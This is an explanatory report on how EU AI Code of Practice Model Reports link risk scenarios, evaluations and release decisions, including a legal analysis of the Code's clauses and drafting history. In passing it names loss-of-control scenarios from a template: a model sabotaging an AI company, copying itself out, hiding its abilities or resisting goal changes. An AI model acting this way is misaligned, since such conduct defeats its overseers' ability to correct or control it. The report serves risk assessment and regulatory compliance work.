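# Safety and Security Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI: Linking Risk Scenarios, Evaluations and Release Decisions

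## What a Model Report is and who must file one

A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains what large-scale harm the model could help cause, how the developer tested for it, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that have signed are called signatories. The developer submits the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

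Few companies have to write a Model Report. The requirement is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models "with systemic risk", a legal category for the most advanced models.

### The duties in Article 55

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Some of its duties fall on every provider of a general-purpose model, a provider being whoever develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk carry further duties under Article 55(1). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts copies of the Act and the Code, reproduces the provision in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. These providers must:

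- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them with possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, without undue delay;
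- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

Article 55(1) does not specify how much evaluation is enough, what format the results should take, or the level of risk above which a provider may not release a model. Two companies could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim, in good faith, to have complied. The Code supplies most of the missing detail.

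### The legal weight of the Code

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Transparency and Copyright chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, Safety and Security, is relevant only to providers subject to Article 55. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the work on the Safety and Security chapter, with six vice-chairs.

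Signing is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognised way to show compliance. Article 55(2) allows them to rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard requested by the Commission. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways.

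*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states among the chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Article 55(2) also suggests this, since it gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that meet a harmonised standard, for the duties the standard covers, but not to those that follow a code. So, at least on paper, the Commission could find that a signatory had breached Article 55 even if it had followed every measure in the chapter.

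A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55(1). It does not have to file a Model Report, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, and it has no agreed template for doing so. Providers can also sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must file Model Reports but show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

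### Which models count

Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation in which each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The threshold was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

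Article 52(1), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive notice while the model is still in training. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission may still designate the model as one with systemic risk.

Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, despite the computation used to train it. The legal definition also centres on capability. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant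 effect on the EU market (through the model's reach, or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole), and can spread at scale along the value chain.

The gap between the definition and the threshold worried the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter. In a statement accompanying the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would fall under it. They reasoned that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which few companies build. But the threshold is a fixed amount of computation, so it does not rise as the most advanced models improve. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold, create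 a fast way to contest the presumption, consider criteria other than computation, or announce that it would enforce the duties only against risks at the frontier.

One company can release many models, so hundreds of models could come from far fewer providers. The 5–15 figure has no legal force, though, so a sixteenth company whose model passes the threshold must comply or contest the classification, regardless of what the drafters intended. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep pace with the state of the art, so the Commission can adopt at least one of the remedies on the chairs' list. Smaller companies covered by the chapter may put less detail into a Model Report if their size and capacity require it.

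Article 2 of the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market includes offering it through an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), as a download, through a cloud service or as part of an application. It also includes purely internal use if the internal process is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU, so a company could owe a Model Report for a model that it never offers to customers.

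The Code's glossary defines "model" to cover all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore cannot limit the assessment in its report to the version the public sees.

### The four specified risks, and the search for others

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must treat as present on its list, for every model:

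- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- **Loss of control.** Humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Among the possible origins in the appendix are misalignment with human intent, deception and self-replication.
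- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A signatory must consider these four risks and must also search for others. Measure 2.1 requires it to compile a list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents, and information from the AI Office and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

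The signatory then uses the legal definition to decide which risks on the list are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which excludes harms that much weaker models could cause just as easily. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The signatory also considers other features, such as how quickly the harm would occur and whether it could be reversed, but these are not decisive.

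The signatory has a good deal of discretion over which risks to add to the four, because it does the filtering itself. The Commission does not seem to treat the four as exhaustive. When its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it listed them and added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A Model Report that dealt with the four and recorded no search for others would fall short of Measure 2.1 and cover fewer risks than the Commission listed.

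### From scenario to release decision

For each systemic risk, the signatory writes risk scenarios, which describe ways the risk might materialise. It runs model evaluations, which are tests or studies of what the model can do, tends to do or causes, and it does risk modelling, which sets out step by step how the model could lead to harm. It uses these to make a risk estimate, which gives the probability and severity of the harm in words or numbers. It then compares the results with risk tiers, which are measurable levels it has defined at least in terms of model capabilities, and leaves a safety margin for error, change and uncertainty. The signatory may proceed if the risk is acceptable; otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This report calls the sequence from scenario to release decision the chain. The signatory documents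 the chain in the Model Report so that someone outside the company can follow it.

### Framework, Model Report and system card

Three kinds of document are easy to confuse here.

The Framework (Commitment 1 of the chapter) is the signatory's standing account of how it assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. It sets out the risk tiers and the reasons for them, the safeguards each tier would require, estimates of when the signatory expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and how responsibility is divided within the company. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

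The Model Report (Commitment 7) applies those rules to a particular model, or to several if one cannot sensibly be assessed without the others. If a Framework defines a level of cyber capability as a tier, for example, the Model Report would contain the new model's test results and the argument that the risk is acceptable given the model's safeguards and a safety margin. It must also describe the model and its expected uses, include available reports from outside evaluators, and describe for the AI Office any material change the model makes to the wider risk landscape. National security law is the only ground for redacting the report.

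A system card is a document that a developer publishes when it releases a model. It usually describes the model, its safeguards and some test results, but the developer chooses what to include. System cards often contain evaluations of the same dangers as Model Reports, but the two documents have different readers and rules. Measure 10.2 of the Code asks signatories to publish summarised versions of the Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A system card might serve as such a summary if it describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The Model Report could still contain information that the system card omits, but the Act requires the AI Office to keep the report confidential, and outsiders have no direct way to find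 out.

### Dates of application

| Date | What applies to providers of models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Article 55 begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

In the year between the first two dates, providers had to comply, but the Commission could not yet compel them to. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the AI Office receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers in that period. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and impose fines.

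Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but did not change when the rules for general-purpose models apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on a system's purpose, to December 2027 and August 2028. Chapter V of the Act, which contains Article 55, still applies from 2 August 2025, according to the amended text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The one exception to that date is Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

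The 2027 date for older models appears in a European Commission FAQ that was still online in August 2026, and it matches what the Commission announced when it received the Code. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models their chapter was written for. All three were on the EU market in July 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply, while any new model from the same companies has to comply from its first day on the market.

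## Whether the Code requires each evaluation to be tied to a scenario

The Code does not expressly require each evaluation to be tied to a scenario. No clause requires a signatory to list its evaluations under each risk scenario, and Measure 7.3, which covers the risk assessment in the Model Report, does not mention scenarios. Readers have to infer from several clauses whether the report must show which evaluation bears on which scenario.

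The omission could matter. Suppose a signatory writes four scenarios for cyber offence, runs ten cyber evaluations and reports all ten results under the heading "cyber offence". The AI Office would see how the model scored, but could easily miss that the signatory had accepted the risk in one scenario without running any test relevant to it.

### The links, clause by clause

Outside the glossary, the chapter by Samwald and colleagues refers to scenarios only in Commitment 2, Measures 2.2 and 3.3, and Appendices 2.2 and 3.2. Scenarios are not mentioned in Measure 3.2, which governs evaluations, or in Commitment 7, on the Model Report. Measure 3.2 calls for methods appropriate to "the model and the systemic risk".

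The table shows how the relevant clauses connect. "Express" means the clause itself mentions scenarios, and "implied" means the connection depends on another clause.

| Clause | What the signatory must do | Link to scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure 2.2 | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each identified systemic risk | Express |
| Measure 3.3 | Carry out risk modelling that will "build on" the scenarios and take the rest of the analysis into account, including evaluations | Express for the modelling, implied for any particular evaluation |
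| Appendix 3.2 | Match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario | Express, but only about how hard to push the model in a test |
| Measure 4.1 | Define measurable risk tiers, at least in terms of model capabilities | None for the tiers; implied for the acceptance decision, which must take risk identification into account |
| Measure 7.2 | Give "a detailed justification" for finding the risks acceptable | Implied |
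| Measure 7.3(1)(c) | Describe the results of the risk modelling | Implied, through Measure 3.3 |
| Measure 7.3(1)(e) | Report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and how the signatory elicited the model | Implied, through Appendix 3.2 |
| Measure 7.3(1)(h) | Justify any claim that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model | Implied, through Appendix 2.2 |

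Under Measure 3.3, the signatory bases its risk modelling on its scenarios and takes into account what it learned from the rest of its analysis, including evaluation results. The modelling results should therefore reflect both the scenarios and the evaluations. But the Measure does not require every evaluation to be used in the modelling, or every scenario to have a corresponding evaluation.

The Code links evaluations to scenarios partly through elicitation. Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires the report to describe how the signatory elicited the model "pursuant to Appendix 3.2", and that appendix requires the elicitation to match the misuse actors in the scenario. Since it is hard to describe the match without describing the actors, the report should contain at least part of the scenario next to the evaluation results for risks that involve a malicious user. This is not a full mapping, because a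 signatory could elicit the model to the level of the most capable actor in any of its scenarios and describe that level once. The requirement also does little to link evaluations to scenarios in which the model itself causes the harm, because there is no misuse actor to match.

A signatory can avoid some of the Code's work, such as external evaluations, for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". One condition in Appendix 2.2 is that the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model, and the signatory must justify in the Model Report how the model meets that condition. If Model Reports could otherwise leave out scenarios, a report on a modest update would, oddly, have to discuss them more directly than a report on the company's most capable model to date.

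### Arguments for a duty to show the link

Measure 7.3(1) requires the signatory to describe the results of its risk identification and analysis, along with "any information relevant to understanding them". Under Commitment 2, identification includes both finding the systemic risks and developing scenarios for them. Scenarios are therefore among the results of identification, and the report has to describe them even though Measure 7.3 does not name them. Items (a) to (h) do not narrow this requirement, because they follow the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a non-exhaustive minimum.

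The phrase about relevant information probably covers the link as well, because a reader needs the scenario to interpret a score. A high score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities is alarming if the scenario involves attackers who lack that skill, but much less so if the attackers could already find vulnerabilities without the model. Item (f) of the same Measure supports this reading. It requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, partly "to facilitate independent interpretation" of the results. The AI Office can do little independent interpretation of a test without knowing what harm the test was meant to help assess.

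Measure 7.2 adds to the case for tying evaluations to scenarios, because it requires the signatory to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Many of these conditions will be failures of assumptions made in a scenario, for instance that an attacker cannot obtain a certain tool. If the report leaves out the scenario, the AI Office will struggle to judge whether the list of conditions is complete.

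In recital (i), Signatories also agree to interpret every Measure "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". This purposive interpretation is particularly important, according to the recital, because AI develops quickly. One of the chapter's stated objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess compliance. A report that gives scenarios and scores without connecting them would make that harder, even if it contained every item on the list.

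Measure 10.1 is ambiguous on this question. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, "including their results and strategies", and provide it to the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment. A signatory could hardly describe its evaluation strategy without knowing why it ran each test, so the Measure supports a duty to know how evaluations are linked to scenarios. It does not show that this link belongs in the Model Report. One could even argue that the link can be left out, since the AI Office can ask for the explanation later, and Measure 10.1 lets signatories wait for a request before they compile some of these records.

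### Arguments against

The most obvious objection to reading the Code as requiring a scenario for each evaluation comes from the wording of Measure 7.3(1). Its items refer by number to Measures 2.1 (finding the risks), 3.3 (modelling them) and 3.4 (estimating them), but not to Measure 2.2, on scenarios. The drafters were careful with cross-references throughout the chapter, and adding one to Measure 2.2 would have settled the matter. A provider could also object that if "any information relevant to understanding" the results covers everything a regulator might find helpful, the detailed list that follows has little purpose.

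A second objection is that some evaluations cannot be tied to a scenario in advance. Measure 3.2 requires signatories to include open-ended testing, with a view to finding "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Testers doing this work are looking for things that nobody has written a scenario about, so a rule that every evaluation must have a scenario would count their tests as defective. This seems to be a decisive argument against a strict one-to-one rule. It has no force against a rule requiring signatories to state what evidence they have on each scenario, or why they have none. The AI Office would mostly care about this kind of rule anyway, since an untested scenario is a gap in the assessment, while a test without a scenario is usually just extra information.

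A signatory could also use the risk tiers to bypass its scenarios. Because Measure 4.1 defines tiers by capability, a signatory could find that a model's evaluation score falls below a tier and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The explanation of why a capability level corresponds to a given amount of harm might appear only in the Framework, where the signatory has to justify its tiers. Commitment 7 allows a Model Report to refer to information that the signatory has already given the AI Office, so the signatory could argue that the link exists in a different document. That argument would be reasonable if the Framework described the scenarios in enough detail, but weak if a new model raised scenarios that the Framework did not anticipate. However, Measure 4.1 also requires the acceptance decision to take into account the information from risk identification, so a signatory cannot ignore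 the scenarios it has written.

Providers can argue from proportionality, under Recital (c), that they need not tie every evaluation to a scenario. The recital makes the "level of detail in documentation and reporting" depend on the systemic risk, and signatories need not duplicate earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A complete map from scenarios to evaluations may well be excessive for a model far behind the state of the art. For a model near a risk tier, however, proportionality supports asking for more detail.

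Providers might also rely on the word "appropriate" in Measure 2.2, which applies to both the number of scenarios and their level of detail. A signatory that wrote one short scenario for each risk would have little to map. The glossary limits this freedom by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under Commitment 2, risk identification is meant partly to make the later analysis and the acceptance decision easier, and a scenario too vague to test would not do that.

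### What earlier drafts required

Earlier drafts were worded more clearly. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) both connected evaluations to scenarios, though in different ways. The European Commission dates the second draft to 19 December 2024, and the third followed in March 2025.

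| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | No separate duty; risk analysis identifies the pathways to harm | At least one for each selected risk, with its pathways to harm and sources of risk | An "appropriate" number, in "appropriate" detail, for each identified risk |
| Evaluations | Each takes account of pathways to harm and uses "relevant scenarios" | Evaluations inform risk indicators for relevant scenarios | Methods suit the model and the risk; scenarios matter for elicitation |
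| Risk tiers | May rest on capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm | May rest on similar terms; signatories explain how each tier relates to harm, for example with a scenario | Must rest on capabilities; may add other metrics |
| Model Report | "Clear chain of reasoning" from evidence to safety claims | Results of the assessment, and justifications for release | "Detailed justification", plus an itemised list of results |
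| Performance indicators | Yes, many with numerical targets | No | No |

In the second draft, Measure 10.2 comes closest to tying each evaluation to a scenario. It would have required each evaluation to target at least one relevant risk and take into account the pathways to harm "it is providing evidence for". A signatory that ran a test without any pathway in mind would have broken the commitment. Measure 5.3 of the same draft required the "clear chain of reasoning", which the drafters introduced as a compromise. The first draft had required the Model Report to match what the company used internally for its decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could start it. The drafters replaced that requirement with one for the reasoning behind release decisions.

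The third draft put scenarios in a separate Measure, II.3.2, to improve "the flow" between identifying risks and analysing them. Measure II.4.4 required evaluations to inform "systemic risk indicators" for the relevant scenarios. These indicators were metrics that track how close a model is to a risk tier. Risk estimates also had to draw on the scenarios. If these provisions had survived, a signatory would have found it very difficult to argue that it could report evaluations without scenarios.

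The final text retains the separate duty to write scenarios but drops the minimum of one for each risk and the list of what a scenario must contain. It also drops the risk indicators, which expressly linked evaluations to scenarios. Estimates need only take account of the information that the signatory gathered under Commitment 2, which includes the scenarios, though the text does not name them. But Measure 3.3 makes risk modelling a compulsory step that builds on the scenarios, whereas Measure II.3.2 of the third draft mentioned it as one optional method of developing them. The final report requirements are also more specific about evaluations than those in the second draft, with items on scoring, elicitation, human baselines and random samples.

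The key performance indicators (KPIs) in the second draft would not have filled the gap, because none of those for the report, the tiers or the evaluations counted how many scenarios had evidence behind them. One target was for the report to compare the risk with and without mitigations for 100% of identified systemic risks. Others were for 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier to be state of the art and for half of those evaluations to have been reproduced. According to the third draft, the drafters left KPIs out and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. For several of the evaluation Measures, they explained that the indicators were open to "specification gaming", in which a company meets the number without achieving its purpose. They dropped the indicator that compared engineering hours spent on elicitation with those spent on the company's largest non-safety project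 because it did not seem to suit the size and structure of many providers.

The drafting history can be read in two ways. A provider can argue that the drafters removed the explicit wording because they meant to leave the matter to signatories. Alternatively, the drafters may have shortened the text and relied on the risk modelling to link scenarios to evaluations, which would explain why they made the modelling compulsory and put its results in the report. The provider's argument is somewhat stronger for individual evaluations, because nothing in the final text replaces the sentence about "each" evaluation. For the reasoning as a whole, the change from a "clear chain of reasoning" to a "detailed justification" looks more like rewording, because it is hard to imagine a detailed justification that does not connect the evidence to the conclusion. In any case, providers signed the final Code,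 and neither draft binds them.

### How a legal study reads clauses like these

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission's digital directorate published in October 2026, shows how lawyers approach the Code's open wording. It covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, so it does not settle whether each evaluation must be tied to a scenario. But Commitment 8 uses similarly general language, and the study applies the usual methods of EU legal interpretation to it. It examines the ordinary meaning of the text (literal interpretation), the surrounding provisions and related law (systematic), and the purpose of the rule (teleological). It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle of reading a provision so that it has a practical effect. The study then compares the Measures with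 best practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

Read literally, Commitments 2, 3, 4 and 7 contain no words requiring a scenario for each evaluation, which favours the provider. The literal reading gives the provider less support for omitting scenarios from the report altogether, because Commitment 2 makes them part of risk identification and the report must describe the results of that identification. A systematic reading also considers the cross-reference to Appendix 3.2 and the rule on similarly safe models, both of which imply that some reports will contain scenarios. The purpose of the chapter favours showing the link between evaluations and scenarios.

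*Effet utile* gives only limited support for requiring scenarios in the report. If signatories could leave them out, the AI Office would have trouble checking Measure 2.2 from the report alone, but it could still request the underlying records under Measure 10.1, so the duty to write scenarios would keep some practical effect. Proportionality affects how much detail a signatory must provide and allows a brief treatment where the risk is low.

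The Code probably requires a Model Report to describe the scenarios and explain what evidence the signatory relied on for each important one, either in the account of its risk modelling or in its justification for release. The signatory does not have to attach a scenario to every evaluation, and it may report open-ended tests under the systemic risk they concern. This reading is an inference, and a provider that gave only results for each risk could reasonably argue that it had complied with the literal text. That argument would save it little work, though, because it needs the scenarios for its risk modelling and the AI Office could ask it to explain its evaluation strategy at any time.

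Signatories could also agree on a common approach through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission describes its purpose as the "coherent application" of the Code. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the taskforce used its third meeting to discuss forecasts of future capabilities and ways to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. Alternatively, the AI Office could issue a short note on what "any information relevant to understanding" the results includes. Recital (i) already commits signatories to interpreting the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, so such a note could settle the question without a change to the Code.

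## Writing the risk scenarios

A signatory needs scenarios for its own risk modelling, regardless of how much of them it includes in the Model Report. It writes them after settling its list of systemic risks, and every risk on that list, including the four specified risks, needs scenarios.

### From a list of risks to scenarios

The signatory analyses each candidate risk to filter the list, and most of the material for the scenarios also comes from that analysis. In Appendix 1, Samwald and colleagues separate the nature of a risk from its sources.

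Besides the criteria in the legal definition, Appendix 1.2 lists six "contributing characteristics". A risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach, materialise faster than safeguards can respond, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or need only a few people to cause disproportionate harm. These characteristics affect what a scenario has to contain. The scenario has to state the number of users if the risk grows with reach, and describe the people involved if a few are enough to cause the harm.

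Public mental health is one of the Code's examples of a risk to consider. If millions of people rely on a model for emotional support and some become more unwell as a result, the harm would grow with the model's reach and could be hard to reverse. But the signatory can leave the risk off its list if a much weaker model would do the same damage. That judgement could change with the next model, so the signatory should record its reasons. Under Recital (g), signatories should also extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends, which makes it harder to drop a risk just because few people use the model today.

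Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as using tools. Ten are propensities, or things the model tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals. The other 13 are affordances and circumstances, such as the number of users or the weak defences of a likely target. A scenario combines several of these into an account of how harm comes about. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticise existing company frameworks for measuring capabilities alone. They argue that capabilities are only a source of risk, and that this approach often misses how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm happens.

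### The parts of a testable scenario

The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario only as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a more specific account, in which a well-formed scenario names the initial hazard or threat, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where existing defences may succeed or fail, and the final harm.

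A scenario is testable if evidence about the model could count against it. Whether a misuse scenario is testable depends mostly on six parts. The table shows them for a ransomware attack on hospitals, in which criminals encrypt the hospitals' files and demand payment. The scenario and all its figures are invented.

| Part | What to state | Invented hospital scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | Who acts, how many they are and what they want | Five criminals who want money |
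| Skill and resources | What they can already do, and their budget and time | Ordinary skills, EUR 50,000 and three months |
| Access to the model | Which version they use and how they reach it | Paid access |
| Steps | Every stage that must succeed, in order | Reconnaissance, entry, spread, encryption, extortion |
| Target | Who or what they attack | 20 hospitals |
| Harm and scale | The type of damage and its size | EUR 100 million in damage |

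Five criminals attacking 20 hospitals in three months would have to handle four each. Labour is therefore likely to be a constraint, and a model that let one person work on several hospitals at once could matter more than one that taught the group a new technique. The claim to test is that the group could carry out all five steps at 20 hospitals with the model but not without it. If the group could manage without the model, the attack would still be serious, but the model would have added little to the risk.

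"Ordinary skills" is still vague. A signatory would need to describe the criminals' experience well enough to recruit comparable people for a study, or at least to choose a fair human baseline. It would also need to add the hospitals' existing defences, which the table leaves out.

The Code gives a good example of a precisely described actor in its rules on protecting signatories' own models from theft. Signatories must consider "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The invented group has half as many people and a twentieth of the budget. These choices affect testing, because the signatory must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in its scenario. If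 the scenario's criminals are weaker than real ones, the tests may also be too weak.

The EUR 100 million is only the damage from one successful campaign by one group. Murray and colleagues model risk using the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each tactic succeeds and the damage from each success. A scenario that could tempt only one group in Europe would carry much less risk than one with identical steps that many groups could copy from each other. The signatory should therefore say how many similar groups it thinks exist. This is also relevant to the legal definition, under which a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale.

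### How many scenarios, and how much detail

Signatories cannot write a scenario for every possible case. Murray and colleagues divide a risk by actor, target and vector (the route of attack), then model the most relevant combinations. Even five types of each would give 125 combinations. Murray and colleagues describe an earlier method, which starts from a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, as systematic but likely to produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

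A few broad scenarios are easier to keep up to date, and staff can apply the same set to each new model. But a scenario such as "criminals attack critical infrastructure" covers attackers with very different skills and targets that fail in very different ways. Testers would not know which attacker to imitate, and a reassuring result for one kind of attack could hide a problem with another.

Narrow scenarios give testers much clearer instructions. They also make it easier to find the bottleneck, the step that would stop the attackers if the model could not help with it. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely. A signatory could write 40 narrow scenarios for cyber offence, judge each one improbable, and overlook that at least one of them will quite likely happen. Measure 4.1 partly guards against this by requiring the signatory to judge each systemic risk as a whole, and then overall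 systemic risk.

The breadth of the scenarios also affects how much work a signatory has to do on its next model. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" only if the signatory foresees no materially different scenario, and the glossary does not define "materially different". If the scenarios are broad, almost anything a new model could do will fit within one of them, which makes the exemption for such models easier to claim. Companies therefore have a reason to write broad scenarios that is unrelated to good risk assessment.

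A sensible rule is to split a scenario when its parts would need different tests or safeguards. An attack on hospitals and an attack on a power grid should be separate scenarios. A hospital attack by a state-backed team should also be separate, because testing for it would need stronger elicitation. Hospitals in two neighbouring countries can probably share a scenario. The signatory can then use broad scenarios to cover the risk and work out a few representative cases in full.

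*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that publishes threat scenarios for each type of risk but keeps them general to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to leave detail out of a public summary, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the scenarios that the company uses internally or sends to the AI Office, which has to keep them confidential.

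### METR's sample scenarios

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies that need a Framework. The August 2025 version and the November revision both contain 17 sample scenarios. In the November version, METR warns that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, so companies should treat the samples as a starting point.

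The table compares the sample scenarios with the tiers and evaluations in the August version.

| Risk | Sample scenarios | Risk tier | Example evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | 4: a destructive worm, an attack on power grids, a ransomware campaign, theft of sensitive data | Solves, half the time, cyber challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) |
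| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 2: a novice makes a pathogen, a novice makes a chemical weapon | Significantly helps non-experts towards a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Four benchmarks on biology and chemistry |
| Loss of control | 11, including sabotage of an AI company, a model copying itself out, and a model hiding its abilities | One tier for automating AI research, one for sabotage | Seven tests of research ability, stealth and self-replication, plus staff surveys, usage data and studies of human productivity |
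| Harmful manipulation | None | Blank | Two studies of persuasion |

METR's template puts the tiers, evaluations and scenarios in three separate parts, with the scenarios under "Risk estimation". It marks the evaluations and scenarios as optional in a Framework. Even if a company filled in every part, the layout would not show which evaluation relates to which scenario. METR's earlier version, based on the third draft of the Code, grouped them by risk, with the cyber tier followed by the cyber scenarios and then the cyber benchmarks. That arrangement makes gaps easier to see, and a company could use it for its own records even though the final Code does not require it.

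A company would have to add a lot to the ransomware sample. In it, an AI system chooses targets, gets into their networks, coordinates simultaneous attacks and evades the police. The victims are organisations whose failure would disrupt supply chains, and the sample leaves the damage as "$X billion". METR does not say who runs the operation, what skills or money they have, how they get access to the model or how many victims there are. The eight-hour tier measures whether a model can solve technical challenges, while this scenario also depends on coordination and on avoiding arrest. In a note on its list of evaluations, METR warns more generally that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm.

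The Code sets no minimum sum, so signatories also have to decide how large a harm must be to include in a scenario. The earlier version put the damage from the ransomware campaign at more than $10 billion, roughly a hundred times the EUR 100 million in the invented hospital scenario. A signatory that modelled only attacks causing billions in damage could miss smaller ones that many groups might repeat. Attacks on hospitals also endanger patients, which a financial estimate does not capture.

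### Scenarios without an attacker

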